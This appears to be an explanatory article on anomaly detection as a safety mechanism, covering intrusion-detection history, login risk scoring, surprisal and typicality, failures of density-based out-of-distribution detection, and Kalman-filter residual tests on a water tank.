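# Anomaly detection as a safety mechanism: how monitors turn unexpected events into alarms

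## What an anomaly detector is and why it is used for safety

An anomaly detector is a monitor that holds a description of how a system normally behaves and raises an alarm when an observation fits that description badly. Such an observation is called an anomaly, whether or not it is harmful. A threat is an event that is harmful or likely to lead to harm, and it can look entirely ordinary. Security teams use anomaly detectors on logins and network traffic, plant operators use them on industrial machinery, and engineers build them into navigation receivers and vehicles. More recently, researchers have tried them on AI models.

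Suppose someone logs in to an account with the correct password at three in the morning, but the account's owner has only ever worked office hours. The password check passes, so stopping this person requires other evidence, such as the hour of the login.

An early worked version of this alarm appears in James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultancy report on how a client could get more out of its audit trails, the logs of who ran what and when. The consultants counted the logins of five users, hour by hour, on two days about twenty days apart. They treated day A as each user's usual pattern, compared it with day B, and added up the squared differences:

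$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{24}(A_i-B_i)^2$$

Users I to V scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41. With a cutoff between 11 and 41, users III and V go on a list for the security officer, who may look into them.

That example has all four parts of a detector. The baseline is the stored description of normal behaviour, here the hourly counts from day A. The anomaly score is a number that measures how badly a new event fits the baseline. The threshold is the score above which the detector raises an alarm, and the response is whatever happens next, here a human inquiry. How well the detector works depends on the choice of each part. In this example, one stray login at three in the morning adds only 1 to the score, so the detector would miss the intruder described above, while an employee with irregular hours would repeatedly trigger false alarms.

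Online services now run the same kind of check on logins, called risk-based authentication. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Pump Up Password Security!*, using 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users of a service belonging to the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor. The baseline is a history of earlier logins, including features such as the network address and the browser. For each feature, the score compares how common the value is among all users with how common it is in this user's own history, so a browser that is popular overall but new to this user raises the score. If the score is low, the service lets the user in. If it is higher, the service asks for more proof, such as a code sent by email, or blocks the login. Wiefling and colleagues found that the system rarely interrupts legitimate users, even at settings that stop more than 99% of attackers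 who have the right password and imitate some of the victim's usual circumstances.

A baseline takes time to build. Microsoft's "atypical travel" check compares the time between two sign-ins with the time needed to travel between the two places. For each new user, it has a learning period of 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first, to establish the user's habits.

Between the alarm and the response, someone or something has to decide whether the unusual event is a threat. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026), a framework for business software, makes this step explicit. The system first decides whether activity is anomalous relative to the baseline, then assigns it to a category of threat or to none, and only then acts. One of its categories is a misconfigured network, which is not an attack but produces strange login patterns and leaves openings for attackers. In the 1980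 design the security officer decided whether an event was a threat, while in risk-based authentication the user in effect settles the question by passing or failing the extra check.

### Why watch for surprise at all

Defenders use anomaly detection because they cannot list every attack or fault in advance and block each one. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist then at the research institute SRI International, made a practical version of this argument in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), the paper that set the direction of later research. She observed that most existing systems have security flaws, that finding and fixing all of them is not feasible, and that owners cannot easily replace the flawed systems they depend on. She added that even in a perfectly secure system, insiders could abuse their legitimate privileges.

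To get around the problem, she hypothesised that "exploitation of a system's vulnerabilities involves abnormal use of the system" (quoted in Gates and Taylor, *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, 2006). If she is right, a monitor can watch for abnormal use without any knowledge of the particular flaw.

Denning's model describes a computer as subjects (mostly users) acting on objects (files, programs, devices). Each action leaves an audit record of who did what to which object, when, what resources were used and any error that resulted. The system uses these records to build profiles, each of which measures one quantity to describe how a subject or group of subjects normally behaves towards an object or group of objects. The quantity is a count (such as logins per hour), the length of time between two events, or the amount of a resource used (such as processor time). A statistical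 model determines when a new value is abnormal. The simplest model sets a fixed limit. Another flags values too many standard deviations from the mean, and others look at several quantities together or at how often one kind of event follows another.

When a new audit record arrives, rules update the matching profiles and test the new value. If the value is abnormal, the system writes an anomaly record containing the event that triggered it (a single audit record, or the total over a period such as a day), the time, and the profile that the event didn't fit. The profile helps whoever reads the alarm see which habit the user broke. The design doesn't refer to any specific weakness or attack, and Denning meant it to work across different computer systems.

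She then listed the kinds of intruder and the trace each should leave. Someone guessing passwords produces an unusual number of failed logins. A masquerader, who uses another person's account, is likely to connect at a different time or from a different place than the owner, and may browse directories where the owner would edit files. A legitimate user who tries to get round the system's protections runs different programs and sets off more access violations. One who leaks documents may log in at odd hours or send output to a remote printer he doesn't normally use, and one who is piecing together secrets from a database retrieves more records than usual. All of these people want something from the system that an account's owner doing ordinary work does not. She extended the list to malicious programs such as viruses, which should increase how often executable files are rewritten.

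James P. Anderson Co. had made a similar point seven years earlier, describing masquerade as "extra" use on top of the account owner's own, but it was more pessimistic about insiders. The firm ranked three kinds of internal intruder by how hard they are to catch from audit records. The masquerader is the easiest. The legitimate user who misuses real privileges is harder, because there may be no extra activity to find. A statistical test will probably never detect an employee who prints Snoopy calendars or pulls two surplus records from a file. The clandestine user is the hardest, having seized enough control of the machine to work below the level at which it keeps its logs, so the monitor receives nothing to compare with a baseline.

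Denning also acknowledged that a change in behaviour can have innocent causes. People switch tasks, learn new skills and make typing mistakes, and software updates change how programs run.

### Signatures, specifications and baselines

Anomaly detection is one of three main ways to detect an intrusion, and its strengths are clearest in comparison with the other two. The descriptions below draw on the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US standards agency NIST. The guide is old, but NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finalizing it.

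Signature detection, also called misuse detection, raises an alarm when an event matches a description of a known threat. One of the guide's examples is an email with an attachment named "freepics.exe", which marks a known piece of malware. The method is simple and very effective against threats already catalogued, but it is brittle, since renaming the file to "freepics2.exe" defeats that signature. An attack also has to exist before anyone can write a signature for it.

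Specification-based detection flags anything outside a description of what is allowed. People write the description from a program's design or a published standard, so the monitor does not have to learn it from past behaviour. Scarfone and Mell cover a form of this under the name stateful protocol analysis. In a file-transfer session, for example, a user who has not yet logged in should do little more than ask for help or supply a name and password, so most other commands are suspicious. If usernames can have at most 20 characters, an argument of 1,000 characters is suspicious too. The method can therefore catch new attacks, and it does not flag behaviour that is rare but permitted. However, specifications take work to write and keep current, and vendors who depart from the standards add to that work. The method also misses any attack that consists entirely of permitted actions, such as a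 flood of individually harmless requests that brings a server down.

An anomaly detector builds its description of normal activity from observation instead of relying on a written one. In the guide's example, web traffic averages 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours, and a share well above that raises an alarm. A computer infected with new malware may send an unusual amount of email or open an unusual number of connections, and the detector can flag this even if no one has seen the malware before. It can also flag a monthly maintenance job that moves large files if the job didn't run while the system was building its baseline. Analysts often struggle to work out why an alarm went off, because many events may have contributed to it.

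The three o'clock login matches no signature, because the password is correct and the software is ordinary. It also breaks no specification, unless someone has written permitted hours into one. Only a comparison with this user's past behaviour gives a reason to investigate it. However, the same kind of comparison might wrongly flag the monthly maintenance job, which signature and specification systems would correctly ignore. Most commercial products combine methods for this reason, and *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) traces proposals to do so back to 1988.

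### Four outcomes

Whatever the method, each event ends in one of four ways. A threat that raises an alarm is a true alarm, and a threat that raises none is a miss. A harmless event that raises an alarm is a false alarm, and one that raises none is a correct silence. To put numbers on this, take the small computer installation that Axelsson imagined, with a couple of dozen users, 100,000 events a day and two intrusions a day. Suppose the detector catches 70% of intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand. Ten days then look like this:

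| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 14 (true alarms) | 6 (misses) | 20 |
| Harmless event | 1,000 (false alarms) | 998,980 (correct silences) | 999,980 |

The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of threats that raise an alarm: 14 out of 20, or 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that raise one, about 0.1%. Precision, which Axelsson calls the Bayesian detection rate, is the share of alarms caused by real threats, here 14 out of 1,014, or 1.4%. Threats are so rare that the security officer faces about seventy false alarms for every true one, even though the detection and false alarm rates look respectable.

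### The engineering root

Engineers used anomaly detection decades before computer security researchers did. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality control in the Bell telephone system, devised the control chart. An inspector plots a measurement from each batch of a product against the average of past batches, with limits usually three standard deviations to either side. If a point falls outside the limits, the inspector looks for a cause, such as a worn tool or bad material. The 1980 security report used nearly the same rule, though it did not mention factories. Its prototype reported any session whose connection time, data volume or other measure was more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean.

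From the 1970s, control engineers replaced the fixed average with a mathematical model of the machine. The model predicts what each sensor should read, given the commands the machine has received, and the monitor examines the residual, the difference between that prediction and the measurement. An aircraft in a steep turn gives readings far from its average even when nothing is wrong, but the residual stays small if the model accounts for the turn.

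The engineering tradition had one advantage over security, because monitoring a bearing doesn't change how it wears out, whereas an intruder can study the monitor and adapt.

### Two assumptions

Anyone who uses an anomaly detector for safety assumes both that threats look unusual and that unusual events are threats. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. The detector misses threats that look ordinary and raises false alarms about harmless events that look unusual.

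Gates and Taylor argue that both claims were plausible for the single machines Denning had in mind but much weaker for networks. They cite traffic logs from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where on one arbitrarily chosen day 138 outside computers each probed at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. Together they made about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of incoming connections that succeeded. If probing counts as hostile, then hostile traffic was normal on that network, and a baseline built from it would have treated the probes as normal. To show that anomalies need not be hostile, Gates and Taylor cite a 1990 study of a computer science department's network. The anomalies it found were caused by a storm of broadcast messages, a malfunctioning node, a new protocol and a graduate student's project, none of them malicious. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson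 later made the related complaint that detectors leave operators to work out what an anomaly means.

Denning raised both problems at the end of her paper. She asked whether the approach could tell anomalies caused by intrusions from those with other causes, and whether it would detect most intrusions or leave a significant share undetectable. Nineteen years later, Gates and Taylor complained that the field had still not tried to answer her questions.

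## How a detector measures surprise

The 1980 login report scored a day's activity by adding up squared differences from an earlier day. A more general method starts from probability. The baseline becomes a model that gives a probability to everything that might happen, and the anomaly score is the surprisal of what did happen:

$$\text{surprisal}(x)=-\log_2 p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability the model gave to event $x$, and surprisal is measured in bits. An event with probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprisal, an event with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their surprisals add, and a detector can keep a running total over a session. Zohrevand and Glässer's review of anomaly scores, *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (2019), lists the same quantity as "bits of rarity".

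### The score depends on the model and the description

Surprisal depends on the model as well as the event. If a hospital keeps a separate model for each employee, a login at three in the morning might have probability 1/4 for a night nurse and 1/1,024 for an accountant. The same login would then score 2 bits for the nurse and 10 bits for the accountant.

The score also depends on how finely the model describes events. "A login on a weekday" is close to certain and has almost no surprisal, and hardly anything stands out when events are described this coarsely. If the description adds the network address, the browser version and the time to the millisecond, every login is unique. The designer has to pick a level of detail in between, usually without knowing what the threats will look like.

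Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of pictures showing 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. Suppose half the pictures show dogs, and the breeds within each species are equally common. A model that distinguishes breeds gives each dog breed a probability of 1/2,000, or 11 bits of surprise, and each cat breed 1/20, or 4.3 bits. It therefore rates every dog as a hundred times less probable than every cat, though neither animal is out of place. A model that only distinguishes "dog" from "cat" gives both 1 bit. This coarser model is better for detecting a giraffe but useless for detecting a new breed of dog.

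Zohrevand and Glässer describe a partial correction, "bits of meta-rarity". It replaces the probability of the event with the probability of seeing anything at least as improbable:

$$-\log_2 P\big(p(X)\le p(x)\big)$$

In the model of breeds, half of all pictures are as improbable as a picture of a dog, so a dog scores 1 bit instead of 11, and a cat scores 0. This correction makes scores from different detectors easier to compare. Zohrevand and Glässer point out that with plain surprisal, the same threshold produces many more alarms on data with a long tail of rare values than on data without one. The correction does not address the choice of features.

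### When an event is too ordinary

Take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and a monitor that scores 1,000 flips at once. Each head has 0.152 bits of surprisal and each tail has 3.322. A typical run contains about 900 heads and 100 tails, which gives

$$900\times 0.152+100\times 3.322\approx 469\text{ bits.}$$

A run of 1,000 heads has only 152 bits of surprisal. A detector that flags only high surprisal would let it through as the most normal result possible. But the chance of that run is $0.9^{1000}$, or about 2 in $10^{46}$. Anyone who saw it should conclude that someone had swapped the coin or that the recording device had jammed.

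The all-heads run is the most probable single sequence. More than $10^{139}$ sequences contain exactly 100 tails, and although each is far less probable than all heads, together they account for about 4% of the total probability. Sequences with slightly more or fewer tails account for most of the rest. About 95% of runs have a surprisal between 409 and 529 bits. The all-heads run has a surprisal more than ten standard deviations below the average.

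Information theory has a name for the sequences that do turn up. The entropy $H$ of a source is its average surprisal per symbol, here 0.469 bits per flip. A sequence of $N$ symbols belongs to the typical set if its own average is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the entropy:

$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\log_2 p(x_1,\ldots,x_N)-H\right|\le\epsilon$$

For long sequences, nearly all the probability lies inside this set, so a detector can raise an alarm when surprisal is too far above or below its expected value. The all-heads run, with an average surprisal of 0.152, triggers the alarm.

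The two-sided test also misses some anomalies. A run of 900 heads followed by 100 tails has a surprisal of 469 bits, so it counts as typical, though nobody would believe that the coin produced it. To catch it, the detector needs another feature, such as the number of switches between heads and tails, which is about 180 in a normal run but only one here. Li and colleagues object to typicality in general because what looks typical by one feature can look absurd by another, and someone has to choose the feature.

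### How far an observation changes beliefs

A different way to catch the all-heads run is to measure how much it changes an observer's mind. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi call this Bayesian surprise. The observer starts with a probability for each of several hypotheses $M$, sees the data $D$, and updates. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, from the old beliefs to the new ones:

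$$S(D)=\sum_M P(M\mid D)\,\log_2\frac{P(M\mid D)}{P(M)}$$

Suppose the observer is 99% sure that the coin is the usual one and gives a 1% chance to a coin with two heads. After 1,000 heads, the observer is practically certain that the coin has two heads, and the Bayesian surprise is $\log_2(1/0.01)$, or 6.6 bits. An ordinary run of heads and tails rules out the two-headed coin, but the observer hardly believed in it to begin with, so the score is only 0.01 bits. Bayesian surprise therefore correctly ranks the suspicious run above the ordinary one, whereas surprisal ranked it far below.

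However, the measure registers only possibilities that the observer has already considered. If an observer is completely certain that the coin is the usual one, no sequence can change that belief, so every sequence scores zero.

Sources also differ on the formula. *A probabilistic tour of visual attention and gaze shift computational models* (2016) gives the version above, *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) swaps the old and new beliefs, and *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) attributes both versions to Itti and Baldi. In the coin example, swapping them to put the old beliefs first gives a single tail an infinite score, because the tail rules out a hypothesis the observer had given some probability.

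*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) traces Bayesian surprise to a 1995 design that used it to reward a learning program for curiosity, not to raise alarms. Itti and Baldi reported in 2009 that it attracts people's attention in moving scenes. Bayesian surprise sometimes gives similar results to surprisal. For example, *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) scored sequences in which objects break the expected rules of physics, and found only slight differences between the two measures.

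### Why the units matter

Coin flips and breeds fall into separate categories, each with its own probability. A measurement such as a delay or a temperature can take any value in a range, and the probability of any exact value is zero. Models of such data therefore use a probability density, which is probability per unit of the measured quantity. Surprisal is then the negative logarithm of the density, so its value depends on the units.

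A change from seconds to minutes does little harm, since it shifts every score by the same amount. Other changes reorder the scores. Suppose the delay between two messages is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10 seconds. The density is 1/9 per second throughout, so no delay is more surprising than another. If an engineer instead records the rate, which is one divided by the delay, the long delays bunch together at the low end of the new scale and the short ones spread out. A 10-second delay now has a density of 11.1 and a 1-second delay has 0.11, so the short delay has gained 6.6 bits of surprisal relative to the long one, even though the messages and what the engineer knows about them are unchanged.

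Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turned this into a general argument. If $f$ is any reversible way of rewriting the data, the density changes according to

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

where the last factor measures how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. They propose as a principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, rewriting the data reversibly should not change which events count as anomalies. Density scores violate it badly. Under mild conditions, some rewriting makes the density equal everywhere, and then neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single anything out. Another rewriting gives every point whatever score one likes. In two or more dimensions it is even possible to swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving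 the overall distribution exactly as it was.

Le Lan and Dinh show that ordinary pixel values can have a similar effect on a detector to features designed to sabotage it. They generated an image in which nearly all pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but the blacks are spread over a thousand times as much of the colour scale, so black and white have equal density. A perfect density model therefore flags only the dark grey pixels, which look much like the black ones around them.

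Le Lan and Dinh's preferred solution is to divide the density by a second one that describes where anomalies might come from. Any stretching changes both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. This method requires an explicit guess about the anomalies, but plain density scoring also makes one implicitly. Dividing by a constant doesn't change how points rank, so a density threshold is equivalent to a ratio test that assumes anomalies are spread evenly over whatever scale the data happen to use.

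Sorting the data into separate categories doesn't remove the problem. Reversibly re-encoding the data doesn't change the categories' probabilities, but those probabilities still depend on where the boundaries lie, as with the breeds of dog.

### Image models and house numbers

Until 2018, many researchers expected that the density learned by a good generative model (a network that learns to produce new examples like its training data) would reveal inputs unlike that data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a model that can compute the exact density of any image. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of frogs, horses, trucks and other things, and then used it to score photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN.

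The house numbers had lower surprisal than new CIFAR-10 photographs, averaging 2.389 bits for each of the 3,072 numbers that make up an image, compared with 3.464 for the photographs. Over a whole image, the gap is about 3,300 bits. A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave lower surprisal to handwritten digits (1.833 bits) than to clothing (2.958 bits). Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five copies of Glow did not fix the problem. A model trained on house numbers did not give lower surprisal to the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the effect ran in only one direction. Images of a single flat colour had the lowest surprisal of all, at 0.589 bits, which makes them the counterpart of the all-heads run.

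Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that the house numbers "sit inside" the photographs. The house numbers' pixel values have roughly the same average but vary less, so they lie nearer the centre, where the density is high. To test this explanation, the researchers moved images towards mid-grey, and the density rose.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, proposes typicality as the explanation. It starts from a bell-shaped distribution in $d$ dimensions. The density peaks at the centre, but almost all samples lie about $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations away because there is much more volume at that distance. Similarly, the trained model never generates house numbers, even though it gives them a high density. The paper's detector compares the average surprisal of a batch of images with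 the average on the training data, and raises an alarm if the difference in either direction is larger than normal batches produce. It caught several of the difficult cases, but results for the same pair of image collections varied drastically between kinds of model. The test also misses foreign data whose typical set lies inside the model's own.

Other explanations followed. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simpler images tend to have higher densities, and that correcting the score for complexity gave good detection. Later work traced part of the effect to the design of models like Glow, which respond mainly to fine local detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels, both plentiful in images of house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh's argument implies that better models would not be enough, since even a perfect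 density can rank events in the wrong order.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can give an image a high density and still never produce it. Probability is density times volume. Suppose a model spreads almost all its probability evenly over a line one metre long, but puts the remaining millionth into a sliver a ten-millionth of a metre wide. The density in the sliver is ten times as high as elsewhere, yet only about one sample in a million lands there. Simple images can occupy such slivers because they vary in fewer independent ways than complex ones. Complex images don't show the same effect, because a model that gave high density to the large region they occupy would generate images from it. Kamkari and colleagues estimate the number of independent directions of variation around an image, and accept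 the image as normal only if both this number and the density are high. The method matched or beat the best results from detectors built on the same models.

*Resultant* (2024) still calls the fundamental reasons for the failure unresolved, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still takes the failure as its starting point. It argues that the main remedies, though different, all compress the model's knowledge into one or a few numbers. Newer image generators have the problem too. Li and colleagues took a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise step by step) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The model often reconstructed close-up pictures of textures accurately even though it had never trained on them, so its reconstruction error was useless as a warning.

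### Distance from the familiar

Many detectors measure how far an event lies from known normal events instead of estimating density directly. The simplest version uses the distance to the nearest stored examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) describes this as an indirect estimate of density, since an event with no close neighbours lies in a low-density region.

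A plain distance ignores how features vary together. In a pump, for example, temperature and pressure may rise and fall in step. Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, takes this into account:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of measurements, $\mu$ is the list of their averages, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how strongly each pair moves together. Suppose temperature and pressure have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, $D$ is 2.1. If temperature is two standard deviations above average and pressure is two below, $D$ is 8.9, although the straight-line distance from the average is the same. The second reading breaks the usual pattern between the two sensors and may mean a leak or a broken gauge.

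For data with a bell-shaped distribution, surprisal equals $D^2$ times a constant, plus another constant, so the two rank events in the same order. Mahalanobis distance therefore also misses events that are too ordinary. A pump whose temperature and pressure readings stay at exactly their averages for hours scores zero throughout, even if both gauges are stuck. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the distance, because the covariance matrix rescales along with the readings, but taking logarithms of the readings does change the ranking.

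For images or text, engineers usually measure distance using features from inside a neural network rather than the raw data. The network is usually a classifier, trained to sort inputs into a fixed set of labels. For each label, they average the features of the training examples, and the anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input's features to the nearest average. The other popular score is based on the highest probability the classifier assigns to any label, with a low value suggesting that the input is unlike the training data.

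### Why neither score detects foreign inputs reliably

An out-of-distribution input is one drawn from a different source than the model's training data, such as a picture of an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Li and colleagues argue that feature distance measures whether the network's summary of an input is unusual, and label uncertainty measures whether its prediction is split between the labels it knows, but neither measures whether the input came from a different source. A network trained to tell cars from trucks may not learn the features that distinguish a dog from either. If a dog shares the features the network uses to identify trucks, the network will label it a truck with high confidence.

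In one test, a network was trained to sort aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and was then shown pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance scored an AUROC of only 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random foreign input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In a second test, a small network trained on cars and trucks was as confident about many dogs as it was about real trucks.

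These networks had only two or three labels, so tests with many labels are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues took networks trained on the 1,000 labels of ImageNet and gave a simple classifier examples of both familiar and foreign features, an advantage that no real detector has. Even then, the classifier could not fully separate the two on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little strong because their classifier could only draw straight boundaries and a more flexible one might do better.

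Features unrelated to the difference were a second source of error. When the researchers used the foreign images to pick the most informative directions in feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one foreign collection made detection worse on others, so someone who doesn't know what the foreign inputs will be can't know which directions to keep.

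Label uncertainty was an unreliable sign that a picture was foreign, because it could be high for familiar pictures and low for foreign ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network correctly spreads its probability across several labels even though the photograph is familiar. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from foreign pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Foreign pictures of striped textures received high-confidence labels, so detection was close to guessing.

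The researchers then tested 14 networks on three foreign collections, setting the threshold to let through 95% of familiar images. On average, the most common uncertainty score missed 66.5% of the foreign images. Bigger networks with broader training missed fewer. On the collection closest to ImageNet, the miss rate fell from 83% for a small network to 56% for the largest. A language model that classified pairs of sentences with 96% accuracy missed about 95% of pairs drawn from image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia.

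Li and colleagues also tested the usual repairs:

- Combining distance with uncertainty helped on some collections and not on others.
- Training the network to be unsure about a set of sample outliers improved detection of most new kinds of object. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar kinds of object when the photographs came from other collections or had digital corruptions such as blur.
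- Adding an "anything else" label worked only when the foreign examples in training resembled the ones that came later.
- Measuring the network's uncertainty about its own parameters became less useful as the training data grew, because that uncertainty shrinks with more data while foreign inputs remain just as foreign.

The same criticism applies to generative models. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best model of the familiar data is centred on 0, so it gives −2 the same surprisal as 2 and has an AUROC of about 0.86 as a detector. A model centred very far to the left describes the data badly, but it ranks values by how far right they lie, which raises the AUROC to 0.92. Good detection depends on how probable a value is under the foreign source compared with the familiar one, and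 a model of the familiar source provides only half of that comparison. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) builds on this argument and treats the ratio of the two densities as the best possible score.

There is a strong case against using either score as a general test for foreign inputs, but both can still be useful. In 2022, Diers and Pigorsch got good detection on common benchmarks by assuming that a well-trained network usually does not clearly favour one label for a foreign input. However, a network can be less confident on foreign inputs on average and still label many of them confidently. It can also be unsure about familiar inputs. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that when some training labels are wrong, familiar images that a network misclassifies with low confidence become hard to tell from foreign ones.

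*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) is the closest thing to a published reply to Li and colleagues, though Balachandran presents it as complementary to their work and not as a rebuttal. Balachandran shows that some poor results come from faulty tests. One detector scored an AUROC of 0.326 on a collection of scanned documents, worse than guessing. The test labelled office memos as foreign, but the model had trained on memos and the baseline included them, so the detector was correct to treat them as familiar. With memos removed from training, the score rose to 0.911.

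Once the tests were clean, however, the results supported Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings, a simple classifier trained on labelled foreign examples detected foreign inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only on familiar data matched it. The signals contained the information needed to recognise a foreign input, but the detectors did not learn where to find it from familiar data alone.

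## How residual detectors compare a prediction with a measurement

A detector for photographs has to learn what is normal from examples. For a water tank, an engineer can calculate it from the size of the tank and the flow through its pipes. That calculation serves as the model, a gauge measures the level, and the residual is

$$r=\text{measured level}-\text{predicted level}$$

Suppose a pump fills a tank with a cross-section of 154 cm², and a pipe near the bottom drains it. These dimensions come from a laboratory rig on which Ding, Li and Liu (2022), in *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems*, tested fault detectors. The outflow depends on the height of the water, $h$:

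$$Q_{\text{out}}=0.60\times 0.5\times\sqrt{2gh}$$

The pipe has a cross-section of 0.5 cm², the coefficient 0.60 allows for losses at the outlet, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 981 cm/s². At a level of 20 cm, 59.4 cm³ of water leaves each second. If the pump delivers 75 cm³ a second, the level rises by 1.0 mm in one second, so the gauge should next read 201.0 mm. If it reads 203.0 mm, the residual is +2.0 mm.

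A monitor that checked only the water level could miss a leak. Many tanks have an automatic controller that runs the pump faster when the level drops, which keeps the level near its target while water drains away. The model also receives the pump command, so it accounts for the extra inflow and predicts a higher level than the gauge shows. The residual therefore stays negative.

### How a Kalman filter makes the prediction

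Nobody knows the true level exactly, because the gauge is noisy and the pump's flow fluctuates. If the monitor started each prediction from the last raw reading, it would carry that reading's noise forward. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for this problem, keeps a running estimate of the level instead. Each second it moves the estimate part of the way towards the new reading, then uses the model to project it one step ahead. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, write both steps as one equation:

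$$\hat{x}_{k+1}=F\hat{x}_k+Gu_k+L(y_k-C\hat{x}_k)$$

Here $\hat{x}_k$ is the predicted state of the plant at time $k$, $F$ describes how the state changes by itself, and $G$ describes the effect of the command $u_k$. The sensor readings are $y_k$, and $C$ converts the predicted state into the readings expected from it. The term in brackets is therefore the residual, and the gain $L$ sets how much the filter corrects its estimate in response to it.

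The gain depends on how reliable the prediction is compared with the gauge. Suppose the gauge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 mm, and fluctuations in the flow disturb the level by about 0.4 mm each second. After running for a while, the filter's predictions settle to an error of 0.6 mm. The gain is then about

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2+0.8^2}=0.36,$$

so the filter moves its estimate 36% of the way towards each new reading. The same two numbers give the expected spread of the residual. The prediction error and the gauge noise are independent, so their variances add up to $S=0.6^2+0.8^2=1.0$ mm². A healthy tank therefore produces residuals that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 mm.

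The correction step can hide a faulty gauge. If the gauge suddenly starts to read 3 mm too high, the first residual averages 3 mm. The filter then shifts its estimate towards the false reading, so the next residuals average about 1.9, 1.2 and 0.8 mm. After about ten seconds, the estimate includes nearly all the error and the residuals look normal again.

A leak affects the residual for longer because it keeps removing water, so the corrections never bring the average residual back to zero. In this tank, a leak of 5.6 cm³ per second, just under a tenth of the normal outflow, keeps the average residual at −1 mm for as long as the leak lasts.

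### The chi-squared test

To decide whether a residual is large, the monitor compares it with its expected spread. The usual score is

$$z=r^{\top}S^{-1}r$$

where $r$ lists the residuals of all the sensors and $S$ is their covariance matrix. This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance between the residuals and zero. For a single gauge it is $r^2/S$, so a residual of 2.0 mm scores 4.0.

If the model is correct and the noise follows a bell curve, $z$ has a chi-squared distribution, a standard distribution for sums of squared noise. Its only parameter, the number of degrees of freedom, here equals the number of sensors. The threshold therefore depends only on the number of sensors and the chosen false alarm rate, so a tank and a chemical reactor that match on both would use the same threshold.

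Operators often find it easier to think about the average run length, the average number of readings between false alarms. If successive scores are independent, it is 1 divided by the false alarm rate. Suppose the monitor reads the gauge once a second. A false alarm rate of 5% needs a threshold of 3.84 and produces a false alarm every 20 seconds on average, too often for operators to tolerate. An average of one false alarm a day requires a rate of 1 in 86,400 and a threshold of about 19.2. About a quarter of days would still have two or more false alarms.

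The higher threshold makes faults much harder to detect. With a threshold of 3.84, which corresponds to a residual of 1.96 mm, a fault that shifts the reading by 3 mm (three standard deviations) triggers an alarm on the first faulty reading about 85% of the time. With a threshold of 19.2, which corresponds to 4.39 mm, the noise has to add at least 1.39 mm in the same direction as the fault, so the chance of detection falls to about 8%. If the fault is a constant error in the gauge, the filter's estimate shifts to match it before later readings can help much, and the test misses about nine such faults in ten.

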